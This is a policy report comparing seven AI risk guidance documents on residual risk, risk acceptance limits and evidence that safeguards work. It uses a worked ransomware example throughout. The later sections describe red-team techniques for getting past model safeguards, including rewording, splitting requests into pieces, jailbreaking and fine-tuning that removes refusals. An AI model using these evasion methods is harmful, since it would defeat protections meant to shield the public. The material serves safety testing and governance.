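# What AI risk guidance requires on residual risk, risk acceptance and evidence that mitigations work

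## The seven documents and the three questions

AI risk management is how an organisation identifies the harm an AI system could cause, reduces it, and decides whether to accept what remains. Most of its methods come from older practice in engineering, finance and information security. Since 2023, standards bodies, governments and AI companies have produced a good deal of guidance on it, some for any business that uses AI and some for the few companies that train the most capable models.

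This report asks three questions about what AI risk guidance requires after tests have revealed a danger and the developer has put protections in place. Must the organisation state the risk that remains? Must someone with authority decide to accept it? Must there be evidence that the protections work? Seven documents bear on these questions. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote three of them, and the international standards bodies ISO and IEC wrote two. The others are a pledge that AI companies made at a summit in Seoul and one chapter of a European Union code of practice.

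### Risk, and what remains of it

NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023) defines risk as a composite measure of an event's probability and the magnitude of its consequences. The EU's AI Act similarly defines it as the combination of a harm's probability and severity. ISO/IEC's *Information technology – Artificial intelligence – Management system* (2023), standard 42001, defines risk more broadly as the "effect of uncertainty", which may be good or bad, though a note adds that people often express it as consequences combined with likelihood.

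An example with invented figures shows how the parts fit together. A company is about to release a model that writes software and worries that criminals will use it to build ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Before the company adds any protections, its testers give the model 200 ransomware requests and get usable help with 120. Analysts estimate that a model this helpful would contribute to ten successful attacks a year, costing an average of $2 million each. Likelihood times severity gives an expected loss of $20 million a year. This is the pre-mitigation risk, the risk without any protections.

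The company now adds mitigations, a term for any measures meant to lower a risk. It trains the model to refuse such requests and installs a filter on its outputs. Both measures are also safeguards, because they are meant to stop people misusing the model. So far the company knows only that the measures are in place. ISO and IEC call such a measure a control, and they caution in a note to the definition that controls "may not always exert the intended or assumed modifying effect".

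So the company tests again, using a hired red team, a group that plays the attacker and looks for ways to make the system fail. The team rewords its requests, breaks them into innocent-looking pieces and keeps trying for days. It gets usable help with 20 of the 200. Mitigation verification means gathering evidence like this that a mitigation lowers the risk as intended, so a record that an engineer switched the filter on would not count.

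If the number of attacks falls in proportion to the success rate, which drops from 60% to 10%, ten attacks a year become about 1.7 and the expected loss falls to roughly $3.3 million. This is the residual risk, the risk that remains after mitigations (NIST's framework also contains a second, conflicting definition). Attacks may fall by less than this, because real criminals may be more patient than the red team or may need only one good answer.

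Before testing began, the company set a limit of $5 million a year. This limit is an acceptance criterion, a rule set in advance for judging whether a risk is acceptable. It expresses concretely the company's risk tolerance, which is how much risk it will bear in pursuit of its aims. The estimate of $3.3 million is under the limit, so the model passes. But the estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two, and $6.7 million is over the limit. A company that keeps a safety margin, a buffer between its estimate and its limit, would not treat this result as a pass. Someone senior must now choose whether to mitigate the risk further, release the model more narrowly, not release it, or release it in full knowledge of the remaining risk, which is called risk acceptance.

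Few developers can estimate the cost of misuse this precisely, and a single expected-loss figure can hide important differences between risks. One $1 billion attack every fifty years has the same expected loss as the ten yearly attacks above, but hardly anyone would treat the two alike. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) therefore suggests that developers consider both numerical and qualitative assessments. It also recommends measuring risk against a baseline. The relevant quantity is the marginal risk, the part that would not exist without the model, which is small if criminals already have other tools that write ransomware equally well.

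### Three documents from NIST

The AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) is the earliest of the seven. NIST, an agency of the US Department of Commerce, released it on 26 January 2023, according to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page. It is for organisations of any size and sector that design, develop, deploy or use AI systems. It focuses mainly on the AI system in its setting, although one of its four parts, GOVERN, covers how the organisation runs itself.

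NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) is the central part of a voluntary framework. It lists outcomes that an organisation achieves when it manages risk well. One of them, MEASURE 2.6, is that the system to be deployed "is demonstrated to be safe" and its residual negative risk does not exceed the risk tolerance. Users may choose which outcomes to adopt, and they set the risk tolerance themselves because NIST does not prescribe one.

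NIST is revising its *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), but the notice of this above the framework's text gives no further detail. The White House AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025 told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. No revised draft appears to have come out by early December 2026, so version 1.0 remains the one to use. The deletions would affect outcomes such as GOVERN 3, on workforce diversity, but not the wording on residual risk and tolerance. However, NIST may change more than the Plan listed.

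The generative AI profile, NIST AI 600-1, followed on 26 July 2024. A profile applies the general framework to one technology or sector. This one is for organisations that build or use generative AI, meaning models and systems that produce content such as text, images and code. It lists some 200 suggested actions under the framework's numbered outcomes, and an organisation chooses those that suit its goals. The profile is final, but it uses version 1.0's numbering, so its cross-references would be out of date if the framework were reorganised. NIST is also planning a profile for critical infrastructure and released a concept note for it in April 2026.

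NIST AI 800-1, the guidance on misuse, is much narrower. It covers only deliberate misuse of foundation models that threatens public safety or national security. Foundation models are large models trained on broad data that can be adapted to many tasks. The guidance is mainly for the initial developer, the company that trains the model, with shorter advice for cloud providers, app stores and others along the supply chain. For each objective, it gives practices that could achieve it, recommendations for doing each practice well, and examples of documentation that would show what was done. Organisations may use other practices instead.

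As far as the public record shows, AI 800-1 was still a draft in December 2026. NIST's AI Safety Institute issued the first draft in July 2024 and the second on 15 January 2025, and comments on the second closed on 15 March 2025, according to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. Five days after the second draft appeared, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, one of the instruments the draft is based on.

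NIST has also begun related work on measuring uplift, the extra ability that a person gains from using a model. On 24 November 2026 it released an initial public draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which is open for comment until 22 February 2027. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that a White House order of 29 September 2026 told federal agencies to use instead of "artificial intelligence". Dickey points out in *AI by any other name?* that the order leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now. The AI RMF has kept its name, even on NIST's *Super intelligence* topic page.

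### Two international standards

ISO/IEC 23894, published in February 2023, is guidance on managing risks from AI. It adapts ISO 31000, the general risk management standard, and follows the same cycle of assessing risks, treating them, monitoring the results and recording the work. It is for any organisation that develops, produces, deploys or uses AI, and it covers risk management both across the organisation and for a particular system. It uses "should" throughout and contains no requirements for an auditor to test, so organisations cannot be certified for following it.

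ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, contains requirements, worded with "shall". They cover an organisation's AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and processes through which it directs its work on AI. Organisations of any size or type can adopt the standard if they provide or use products or services that contain AI, so it is open to a hospital that buys a diagnostic tool as well as to the company that trained the model. Among other things, the organisation must write a risk treatment plan setting out which mitigations it will apply to which risks, and have management approve it. ISO/IEC refer readers to 23894 for guidance on how to carry out risk management.

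An organisation may adopt 42001 privately or have an outside body audit and certify its management system. Certification means that the system meets the standard, not that a given model is safe. Two certified companies may tolerate very different amounts of risk because each writes its own risk criteria.

CEN, the European Committee for Standardization, approved the ISO/IEC text as a European standard on 13 March 2026 "without any modification", according to the foreword to the European edition. The requirements are therefore word for word those of 2023, and a company that already met them has nothing to redo. Standards bodies in 34 countries, including the United Kingdom and Türkiye, had until September 2026 to make it a national standard and withdraw any national standard that conflicted with it. Using the standard remains voluntary, and its European status does not by itself help a company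 prove compliance with the AI Act. Harmonised standards, which European bodies write at the Commission's request, do help with that, but only once the Commission has published their reference in the EU's Official Journal.

### The Seoul pledge and the European Code

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024. Sixteen companies joined at first, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and China's Zhipu AI, and a few more joined later. The commitments cover frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models or systems that match or exceed the most advanced ones in existence. Each company promised that before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025, it would publish a safety framework setting out how it would manage severe risks. That deadline has passed, but the promises about how to assess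 and manage risk still apply. No authority enforces them, though a company that breaks them faces criticism from the press, researchers and the governments that hosted the summit.

The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code) was published on 10 July 2025. Independent experts appointed by the European Commission led the drafting. The chapter is for providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, which the AI Act defines as large-scale risk specific to the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). In a statement printed with the Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs write that they had only about 5 to 15 providers in mind. They warn that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years unless the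 Commission adjusts it.

The Code applies to models, not AI systems, but a signatory must consider a model's foreseeable surroundings, such as software that others may build it into. Before placing a model on the EU market, the signatory identifies its systemic risks, analyses each one and determines whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds mitigations and repeats the process. The signatory describes its general approach in a Framework and each model in a Model Report, and sends both to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises such models.

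### What a provider gains by signing the Code

Signing the Code is voluntary, but the law behind it applies to every provider of a model with systemic risk. Article 55(1) of the AI Act requires these providers to evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the model secure. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025.

Under Article 55(2) of the Act, a provider may rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is published. The same paragraph grants a "presumption of conformity" to providers that comply with a European harmonised standard, to the extent that the standard covers the duties, but not to providers that rely on a code. Commentators nevertheless often use the phrase to describe the benefit of signing the Code. CSET (2025), from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown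 University, explains it to mean that regulators will assume that adherence to the Code demonstrates compliance with the Act.

The distinction affects who has to prove compliance or non-compliance. Where a presumption applies, the authority assumes that the provider complies and must find grounds to think otherwise. A signatory of the Code has a recognised way to demonstrate compliance, but it must still show that it did what it committed to do. The Code's statement of objectives states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

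Article 56 requires the AI Office and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, to assess whether a code of practice covers the duties in the Act. The Commission and the Board found this Code adequate on 1 August 2025. Their finding concerns the Code's text, so a signatory cannot rely on it to defend a thin Model Report.

Signing the Code still has practical advantages. The Commission has indicated that it will focus on whether signatories follow the Code, so they know fairly precisely what it will look for. A provider that does not sign must demonstrate other adequate means of compliance and can expect more questions about them. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, as CSET noted, but its duties under Article 55 stayed the same.

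### Grading the demands

Comparing seven texts of such different kinds takes a fixed set of tests, applied to each of the three questions in turn.

A demand is explicit if the text names the thing demanded, implied if an organisation could not do what the text describes without that thing, and absent otherwise. For example, MEASURE 2.6 in the AI RMF implies an estimate of residual risk, though its wording does not require a written one, because nobody can show that residual risk is below the tolerance without first estimating it.

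The strength of the verb is a separate matter, and the table orders the documents by it, from the firmest wording to the loosest.

| Document | Usual form of words | If an organisation disregards it |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | "The organization shall" | An auditor records a nonconformity, and a certificate may be at stake |
| The Code | "Signatories will" | The provider weakens its means of showing compliance with the AI Act |
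| Seoul commitments | Promises by named companies | Public criticism |
| ISO/IEC 23894 | "should" | No formal consequence |
| AI 800-1 | Instructions such as "Establish" or "Consider", as draft recommendations | No formal consequence |
| AI RMF | Outcomes in the present tense | No formal consequence |
| Generative AI profile | Suggested actions | No formal consequence |

A firm verb does not always mean strong legal force. "Shall" in ISO/IEC 42001 binds only an organisation that chooses to claim it meets the standard. "Will" in the Code sounds milder but is backed by a statute and a regulator. If a customer writes the AI RMF into a purchase agreement, the framework's voluntary outcomes become contractual obligations to that customer.

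Explicitness and strength can also differ within a single document. In AI 800-1, NIST recommends that developers establish evidence that a safeguard works before relying on it. The recommendation is very explicit about whether mitigations work, but it comes from a voluntary draft. This report gives the two grades separately because averaging them would hide that difference.

The third question is whether the organisation must record its decision. An unrecorded decision is hard to review a year later, when the people who made it may have left. A record that gives the estimate, the limit and the reasons for going ahead is stronger than one that shows only that a meeting took place.

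The last question is who can check. Under the AI RMF, there may be nobody outside the organisation who can, unless a contract provides otherwise. An organisation certified to ISO/IEC 42001 opens its records to an auditor, and a signatory of the Code sends its Model Report to a public authority. Not every company that made the Seoul pledge published a framework by the deadline. Anyone can read the published frameworks, but readers without access to the test results cannot tell whether a company kept its promises.

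## Setting the limit of acceptable risk before testing

The model passed only because its ransomware estimate of $3.3 million a year was below the $5 million limit the company had already chosen. Without a limit, the estimate would not show whether the company should release the model. If the company had waited until after the tests, the people choosing the limit would have known the estimate, the cost of training the model and the launch date. A limit of $5 million would have looked sensible to them, but if the estimate had been $8 million, a limit of $10 million might have looked sensible too.

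Choosing the limit first also lets testers work out how many attempts they need. Suppose a company decides that attackers must succeed in fewer than 1% of attempts. Its red team makes 200 attempts, and all of them fail. If the attempts are independent and none succeeds, the highest success rate still plausible at 95% confidence is roughly three divided by the number of attempts, which here is 1.5%. The test does not show that the model meets the limit. To show that, the team would need about 300 attempts without a success.

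Under all seven documents, an organisation should have some limit on acceptable risk, but none of them gives a figure. They differ in how explicitly they require this limit and in how much the organisation must explain about its choice.

### Tolerance in the three NIST documents

NIST explains in *Framing Risk* that the AI RMF leaves risk tolerance to its users because the acceptable level depends heavily on the application, and also on laws, industry norms and each organisation's priorities and resources. NIST says organisations should follow any guidelines their sector already has. Where there are none, they "should define reasonable risk tolerance", but NIST does not say what would be reasonable. The framework is voluntary, but MAP 1.5, one of the outcomes in the *AI RMF Core*, explicitly calls for organisations to determine and document their risk tolerances.

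Under the framework, an organisation also uses its risk tolerance to decide how much risk management to do (GOVERN 1.3) and consults outside experts and affected communities "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance" (MEASURE 1.3). A company that sets a high tolerance can therefore justify fewer checks and less outside advice, as well as accepting more risk. If the tolerance was a mistake, those checks and that advice were the most likely way to discover it.

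NIST comes closest to setting a limit itself in a passage about priorities. It says that where severe harms are already occurring or catastrophic risks are present, development and deployment should stop safely until the organisation can manage the risks sufficiently. The organisation still judges which risks are catastrophic and what counts as managing them sufficiently.

The generative AI profile is more practical. Under GOVERN 1.3, it suggests that organisations set minimum thresholds for performance or assurance criteria and review them when deciding whether to approve a deployment. A minimum performance threshold does not always limit the risk of harm. A rule that a model must withstand at least 90% of attacks does so, because it means that no more than 10% may succeed. But a company could instead set a threshold for factual accuracy, which a model could meet while still giving criminals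 very effective help. Other actions under the same heading partly address this problem, such as re-evaluating risk tolerances to account for large-scale harms and planning how to halt a system that poses unacceptable risk.

AI 800-1 is the only one of the three in which the demand for a limit has weakened over time. In the first draft, NIST titled Practice 2.1 "Identify a level of misuse risk which the organization considers unacceptable". A developer would set a threshold for each threat profile, weighing the risk against the model's potential benefits, and write the thresholds down. A threat profile describes who might misuse the model, for what task and with what harm.

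In the second draft, NIST replaced this with a process in which the developer matches the capabilities it expects the model to have with the mitigations they require. The developer documents its criteria for choosing the mitigations and its reasons for thinking them adequate. It is only to "consider" risk tolerance during this process. NIST made a similar change to its advice on model theft. In the first draft, a developer would adjust or halt development until the risk of theft was within its "defined risk thresholds". NIST later changed that condition to the risk being "adequately managed".

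The second draft still implies a limit, because under Practice 5.3 a developer records its basis for concluding that a deployment's risks were within its tolerances. But a developer could follow Practice 2.1 in full and still not set a tolerance until after seeing the test results. NIST did not include this change in the five key updates it listed when it announced the second draft.

### Risk criteria and the Seoul thresholds

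Clause 6.1 of ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to establish and maintain AI risk criteria that help it tell acceptable risks from unacceptable ones. The organisation must compare the result of each risk assessment with those criteria. It must also design its assessments so that repeating them gives consistent, valid and comparable results, which makes it hard to apply a looser limit to one product than to another without explanation. An auditor can check that the criteria exist, but the standard gives no figure for judging whether they are too generous.

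ISO/IEC 23894 gives fuller advice in softer language. It follows ISO 31000 in advising an organisation to specify how much risk, and what kind, it may take in pursuit of its objectives. The organisation should set its risk criteria at the start of the assessment, consider how several risks might combine, and revise the criteria when circumstances change. The AI-specific guidance adds that it should consider its own knowledge of AI and its ability to deal with harm that occurs. This advice gives a company new to AI reason to set a stricter limit than an experienced one.

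In the Seoul commitments, each company promised to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", and to monitor how close its models come to them. It also promised to explain how it chose the thresholds and to give specific examples of situations where a model would pose intolerable risk. Trusted actors, including the company's home government "as appropriate", should contribute to the choice. None of the other six documents involves governments so directly in choosing a limit, although "as appropriate" allows a company to leave them out.

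### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

The Seoul wording doesn't specify what a threshold measures, and the first draft of AI 800-1 had a similar problem. In *Comments on the Initial Public Draft of NIST AI 800-1*, Schuett, Williams, Buhl and colleagues (2024) at the Centre for the Governance of AI pointed out that NIST seemed to use "risk threshold" and "risk tolerance" interchangeably and defined neither. They proposed separate terms. A risk threshold is a limit on the probability and severity of harm. A capability threshold is based on what the model can do and the mitigations that would be adequate for that capability. A red line is a capability that the developer would not accept whatever the mitigations.

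To illustrate the first two, suppose the ransomware company sets its capability threshold at usable help with 50% of the test requests, measured on the model without safeguards. Its risk threshold is the $5 million limit. The table shows three possible releases, again assuming that attacks rise and fall in proportion to the success rate.

| Release | Success rate without safeguards | Success rate after release | Capability threshold of 50% | Expected yearly loss | Risk threshold of $5 million |
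|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, with refusal training and a filter | 60% | 10% | Crossed | $3.3 million | Not crossed |
| Original model, published for download, and users remove the safeguards | 60% | 60% | Crossed | $20 million | Crossed |
| Weaker model, with no safeguards | 45% | 45% | Not crossed | $15 million | Crossed |

The first two releases cross the capability threshold by the same amount, but one leaves six times as much risk. Refusal training and a filter make the model's capability harder to access but don't remove it, so a test of the unprotected model gives the same result whether the safeguards are excellent or absent. When a model crosses the threshold, the company knows it needs mitigations. To learn how much risk remains, it has to test the model again with the mitigations in place, under the conditions in which people will use it.

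Another mistake was setting the capability threshold at a 50% success rate without working out the losses that rate would cause. As a result, the weaker model stays below the threshold but exceeds the risk limit threefold. The company could have calculated the threshold from its $5 million risk limit. At $2 million per attack, that limit allows 2.5 attacks, a quarter of the ten expected at a 60% success rate. The corresponding success rate is 15%, or 30 of the 200 requests. With the threshold there, the weaker model would have needed safeguards too.

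Schuett and colleagues recommend much the same procedure, drawing on *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, a 2024 paper by Koessler and colleagues. They say developers should use risk thresholds mainly to decide where to set capability thresholds, and then release a model only if it lacks the dangerous capability or has adequate mitigations. Risk thresholds are more principled than capability thresholds because they refer directly to harm, but estimates of harm are too unreliable to settle a decision on their own, and developers can test capabilities more reliably.

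This approach reduces the dependence on risk estimates but does not end it, because deciding which mitigations are adequate still requires a judgement about the harm that will remain. Capability tests also have faults. As Schuett and colleagues acknowledge, a model may score well on a test of weapons knowledge because it memorised the answers during training, and merely reordering the answer options has changed scores on popular tests. Even a real capability may cause little harm if users cannot draw it out or use it.

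The Seoul commitments let companies define their thresholds by capability, estimated risk or other factors. Companies also promise to proceed only if residual risks would stay below those thresholds. Residual risk can be compared with a limit on expected harm, but not literally with a capability threshold, since the original ransomware model remains at 60% however good the filter is. A company that uses capability thresholds therefore needs a second rule stating how much risk may remain once a model has crossed one.

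### How the Code builds its criteria

Measure 4.1 of the Code, in the chapter the European Commission published, addresses this gap more fully than the other documents. A signatory first defines risk tiers for each systemic risk it has identified. The definitions must refer to the model's capabilities and may also include its propensities (how it tends to behave), risk estimates and other suitable metrics.

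For cyberattacks, a signatory might define three tiers. In the first, a model helps an experienced programmer write ransomware faster. In the second, it enables someone with no training to carry out a complete attack. In the third, it breaks into well-defended networks without human help. The tiers must be measurable, so a tier can't be defined as "the model is dangerous to businesses". For the second tier, the signatory could run a controlled exercise with novices and set in advance the share who must succeed for the model to count as having reached it.

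At least one tier must be one that the model has not reached. If the model has already reached the third tier, the signatory must define a fourth. Otherwise, the scale would have no tier to prompt stronger protections for a later, more dangerous model. In its Framework, the signatory must also estimate when it will have a model beyond the highest tier reached so far, and describe in general terms the mitigations it would need at each tier. A signatory may plan to release a model that reaches the next tier, provided that it can keep the risk acceptable.

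Some risks do not suit tiers of capability. The Code permits other acceptance criteria for these, but only if the risk is not one of four that it specifies by name:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of human control over models
- cyber offence
- harmful manipulation

A provider therefore cannot avoid measurable tiers for biological weapons by arguing that the subject calls for expert judgement, though it could make that argument about a risk it had identified itself.

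Next, the signatory describes how it will use the tiers or other criteria to decide whether each risk is acceptable. A tier based on capability alone is not enough to decide this, because acceptability also depends on the mitigations. A usable rule for the second cyber tier might be that the risk is acceptable only if a well-resourced red team succeeds in no more than a stated share of its attacks on the protected model. The signatory must also include a safety margin when it applies its criteria.

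A signatory must do the same for the overall systemic risk, since individually tolerable risks may be intolerable together. Four independent risks, each with a 1-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe in a year, together give a chance of about 1 in 250. Probabilities are easy to combine, but the Code also accepts qualitative estimates, and there is no obvious way to add a "moderate" cyber risk to a "moderate" biological one. Signatories have to devise their own method and explain it.

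Finally, the signatory must justify how using the tiers and other criteria ensures that each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. It has to explain why a model that meets those criteria is safe enough, which takes more than showing that it applied them correctly. The Code does not define "acceptable" for this purpose, so the signatory also has to supply a standard and show that its criteria meet it.

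The Code is less strict about timing. A signatory must confirm its Framework at least two weeks before it places the model on the market, but much of the testing may be over by then. A provider writing its first Framework could therefore choose its tiers after seeing some of the results. Later changes are easier to spot, because every update must include a dated changelog that explains what changed and why.

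### Who should draw the line

The table below grades the seven documents on the limit of acceptable risk. The last column lists the outside influences on where an organisation sets that limit.

| Document | Demand for a limit | Record of the limit | Outside influence on its level |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI RMF | Explicit | Explicit | Existing law and sector guidelines |
| Generative AI profile | Explicit, as a minimum threshold | Implied by the approval policy | Suggested input from affected communities on unacceptable uses |
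| AI 800-1, second draft | Implied | Implied by the record that risk is within tolerance | Legal and regulatory obligations |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Explicit | Implied by the documented assessment process | An auditor can check that criteria exist and that the organisation uses them |
| ISO/IEC 23894 | Explicit | Implied by general advice on records | Consultation with interested parties |
| Seoul commitments | Explicit | Explicit, in a published framework | Trusted actors, including governments where appropriate |
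| The Code | Explicit | Explicit, in the Framework | The AI Office can question the justification |

In every row, the organisation that wants to release the system also chooses how much risk is acceptable. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024), a nonprofit in Berkeley, argued in its comments on the first draft of AI 800-1 that developers should not set risk thresholds alone. It said that independent experts and the public should at least be able to criticise the thresholds, and that ideally qualified third parties would set or approve them.

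MIRI also wanted limits stated as numbers, and gave the example of a promise not to deploy a model in a way that creates more than a 1-in-1,000 chance of killing more than 1,000 people. One company keeping to such a limit may not be enough to protect the public. If ten companies each released ten models exactly at that limit, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one such disaster would be nearly 10%, even though every company had kept its promise. Only someone looking at all the releases together could set a limit on the total risk, and most of the people who might die would have no connection to any of the companies.

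Defenders of self-set limits can reply that circumstances differ too much for a common limit. NIST gives this reason for not setting a risk tolerance in the AI RMF. The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024), a trade body with nearly 400 member companies, made a related point about AI 800-1, arguing that models vary in their design, their uses and above all their openness, so some developers can foresee or control misuse better than others.

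The reply is convincing for the AI RMF and the ISO/IEC standards, because they have to cover hospital scheduling tools as well as chatbots. It is much weaker for AI 800-1, the Seoul commitments and the Code, which deal with a few severe dangers to the public. An engineered epidemic would be equally bad whichever company's model helped cause it. Differences in openness affect how likely a model is to contribute to a disaster and which safeguards can prevent it, but they do not justify making people tolerate a greater chance of disaster from one developer than from another.

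A second defence is that nobody can yet measure these risks well enough to enforce a common limit. SIIA said work on understanding and mitigating misuse was in its infancy. It wanted NIST to label practices "aspirational" where no technical guidance existed, partly because legislators borrow from NIST's voluntary guidance, as Colorado did in its AI law. NIST likewise describes methods for evaluating safeguards as "nascent" in its second draft. The problem has persisted, and NIST published its first draft of best practices for measuring uplift only in November 2026.

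MIRI agrees with SIIA about the measurements, conceding that there are no good methods for telling whether a model has crossed a threshold like its own 1-in-1,000. But it reaches the opposite conclusion, arguing that releasing a powerful model widely may be inappropriate if developers cannot tell how capable it is. For the most severe risks, MIRI would require an independently assessed safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a particular setting.

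MIRI has the better argument on who should set the limit. Poor measurement is a good reason to doubt any precise figure, but it is just as good a reason to doubt a developer's finding that its own model falls below its own limit. SIIA itself calls an organisation's own risk tolerance a "subjective" benchmark. SIIA's stronger, practical point is that a legal limit that no test can check would invite either arbitrary enforcement or, as it fears, an expectation that developers reduce the possibility of harm to zero.

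A safety case would not fully solve the problem either. Schuett and colleagues, who also favour safety cases, expect that early ones may simply argue that a model is acceptable as long as it stays within the developer's capability thresholds, and that it does stay within them. An independent reviewer would need to check whether the thresholds themselves are acceptable, as well as whether the model stays within them.

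RAND's *A Response to NIST AI 800-1* (2024) called for more specific recommendations on risk thresholds. Schuett and colleagues list several ways to choose them, including adapting limits from other industries, weighing harms against benefits, surveying the public, and looking at the risks people already live with. These methods could produce very different limits, and there is no agreed way to choose between them. In response to the comments, NIST removed Practice 2.1's recommendation to set thresholds. The new exercise of matching capabilities with mitigations resembles part of Schuett and colleagues' proposal, but it lacks the predefined thresholds they wanted developers to use.

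The Code partly addresses the objection. A signatory still sets its own limit, but it must justify that limit to the European Commission's AI Office, which receives the unredacted Framework within five business days of its confirmation. The Framework must also be "state-of-the-art", which gives the AI Office something to compare it with. The drafters expected only a handful of providers, so officials could realistically compare all the Frameworks and ask why one company accepts a risk that its competitors do not. This comparison would be much less useful if every provider had set a similarly lax limit.

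## Showing that the mitigations worked

A company that has set its limit needs evidence that its mitigations keep the risk below it. Suppose the ransomware company's release notes state that it uses "an advanced filter to prevent malicious code". A reader might take this to mean that the filter works, but the sentence supports much less than that. It runs together four claims, and each needs its own evidence:

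- The company chose the filter to deal with ransomware. A plan that links the filter to that risk would show this.
- It installed the filter. A configuration record would show this, if it covers every route by which people reach the model.
- It tested the filter. A report would show who attacked it, by what methods, for how long and with what success.
- The filter is adequate. To show this, the company has to compare the test result with its limit.

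Choosing a mitigation doesn't guarantee that it is installed everywhere it is needed, that it works, or that it reduces the risk enough. A company may install a filter on its chatbot but forget the separate interface that software developers use. An installed filter may catch only requests that contain the word "ransomware". A test may also show an improvement that is real but too small. Safeguards that cut the red team's success rate from 60% to 30% would halve the risk, but the company's $5 million limit allows a rate of only 15%.

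All seven documents say an organisation should choose and implement mitigations. They differ mainly on who should gather evidence afterwards and what that evidence should be.

### Red-teaming safeguards under AI 800-1

NIST AI 800-1 separates the four claims in the examples of documentation it gives for each practice. A developer records its choice of mitigations (Practice 2.1), lists the safeguards it has implemented (Practice 5.1), summarises "any evidence available" of their efficacy (also Practice 5.1), and records its conclusion about the remaining risk (Practice 5.3). Because the list and the evidence are separate items, a long list of safeguards cannot replace evidence that they work, though a developer with very little evidence could still satisfy the wording "any evidence available".

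NIST's practical reason for the separation is that safeguards are often brittle. It gives the example of models trained to decline harmful requests, which often comply when someone rewords the request or adds text to it. Its main answer, Practice 4.2, recommends that developers use red teams to test whether attackers could get around the safeguards.

The red team starts with a goal set in advance, a defined task and a measure of success. For ransomware, the task might be to obtain code that encrypts the files on a test machine, and the measure might be the share of 200 attempts that produce working code. If the company had left "usable help" undefined until it had the results, it could have decided that only five of the 20 successes counted.

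Some goals are too dangerous or unethical to pursue for real, so a team may use a harmless stand-in, called a proxy task. NIST recommends that the proxy be at least as easy as the real task. If a team fails at an easy proxy, a criminal would probably fail at the harder real task. Failing at a proxy that is harder than the real task is no reassurance, because a criminal might still manage the real one.

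NIST recommends choosing red team members for their ability to succeed, taking account of their expertise, their independence from the developer and any incentives that conflict with the goal. A team that fears losing its next contract if it embarrasses the client may not try as hard as a motivated criminal would. NIST also says the developer should give team members reasons to try hard, hold them accountable for completing the task, and try to remove legal obstacles, for example by waiving terms of service that would forbid the attacks.

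Even a good team usually has less time than real attackers. The developer should therefore compare the team's expertise, resources and time with those of the attackers the developer is worried about, and consider making the team's task easier to compensate for any gap. If there are only two weeks for testing, for example, the developer could give the team extra access to the model or let it work on each part of a complex attack separately. The team should know at least as much about the model as an attacker would. If the team lacks full information about how the safeguards work, the developer should state what is missing.

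The right level of access depends on how the model is released. NIST suggests considering each level an attacker might have, from limited use through an online interface to having the code and parameters, and finding the lowest level at which the team succeeds. In the ransomware example, the 10% success rate holds only while people use the model through the company's own service.

Developers should also consider testing the model without safeguards, with them, and as part of a finished product. If the ransomware company had tested only the protected model, a 10% success rate might have meant that the safeguards were strong or that the model was bad at writing ransomware. The 60% rate without safeguards shows that the model is quite good at it, so the safeguards must account for the difference. (How to report the two levels of risk is a matter for the next section.)

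The company would learn more by testing each safeguard separately, but it would still have to test them together. Suppose the team succeeds 60% of the time with neither safeguard, 20% with refusal training alone and 30% with the filter alone. Refusal training then lets through a third of the attacks that would have succeeded, and the filter lets through half. If the two fail independently, together they let through a sixth, and the success rate falls to 10%. But a request disguised well enough to get past the refusal training may get past the filter for the same reason. If every attack that beat the training also beat the filter, the combined rate would be 20%, which is over the company's limit.

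Practice 5.1 asks developers to establish evidence that a safeguard works before they rely on it. NIST suggests using red-teaming and the performance of safeguards on proxy models, here meaning already deployed models with similar capabilities. Performance on a deployed model is useful evidence because it reflects real attacks, but a filter that worked well on last year's model may miss the more sophisticated code that a new model writes.

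NIST is less firm about safeguards that a developer adds in response to a risk it has found. Under Practice 5.2, the developer should "consider" reassessing the risk by red-teaming the model with the new safeguards in place. That practice alone would let the ransomware company add a second filter after a bad test and release the model without retesting it, but under Practice 5.1 the company should have evidence that the new filter works before relying on it. To satisfy both practices without a new test, the company would need good evidence from elsewhere, such as results for the same filter on a very similar model.

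Under Practice 2.2 of the draft, a developer's plan would include concrete steps to take if measurements suggest that its mitigations are not adequate. Like the limit, these steps are worth setting before the tests, because it is much harder to add "delay the release" to the plan once a launch date is close.

### Robustness and quality of testing in the Code

Measure 5.1 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires signatories to implement appropriate safety mitigations, which must be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure". Its examples of such pressure are jailbreaking (wording prompts to get round a model's restrictions) and fine-tuning attacks (training the model further to remove its refusals). Signatories must also take into account how they will release the model.

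The word "sufficiently" means that the mitigations must be adequate as well as tested. The Code sets no threshold, so the signatory has to use its own acceptance criteria to decide how robust they must be. Measure 7.3 then requires the signatory to describe in its Model Report all its safety mitigations, how they meet the standard in Measure 5.1, and their limitations. The Code's example of a limitation is that training a model on examples of bad behaviour may make it harder to spot bad behaviour later. For the ransomware filter, the signatory might report that it works less well in some languages, or that the red team got past it by asking for the code in small pieces.

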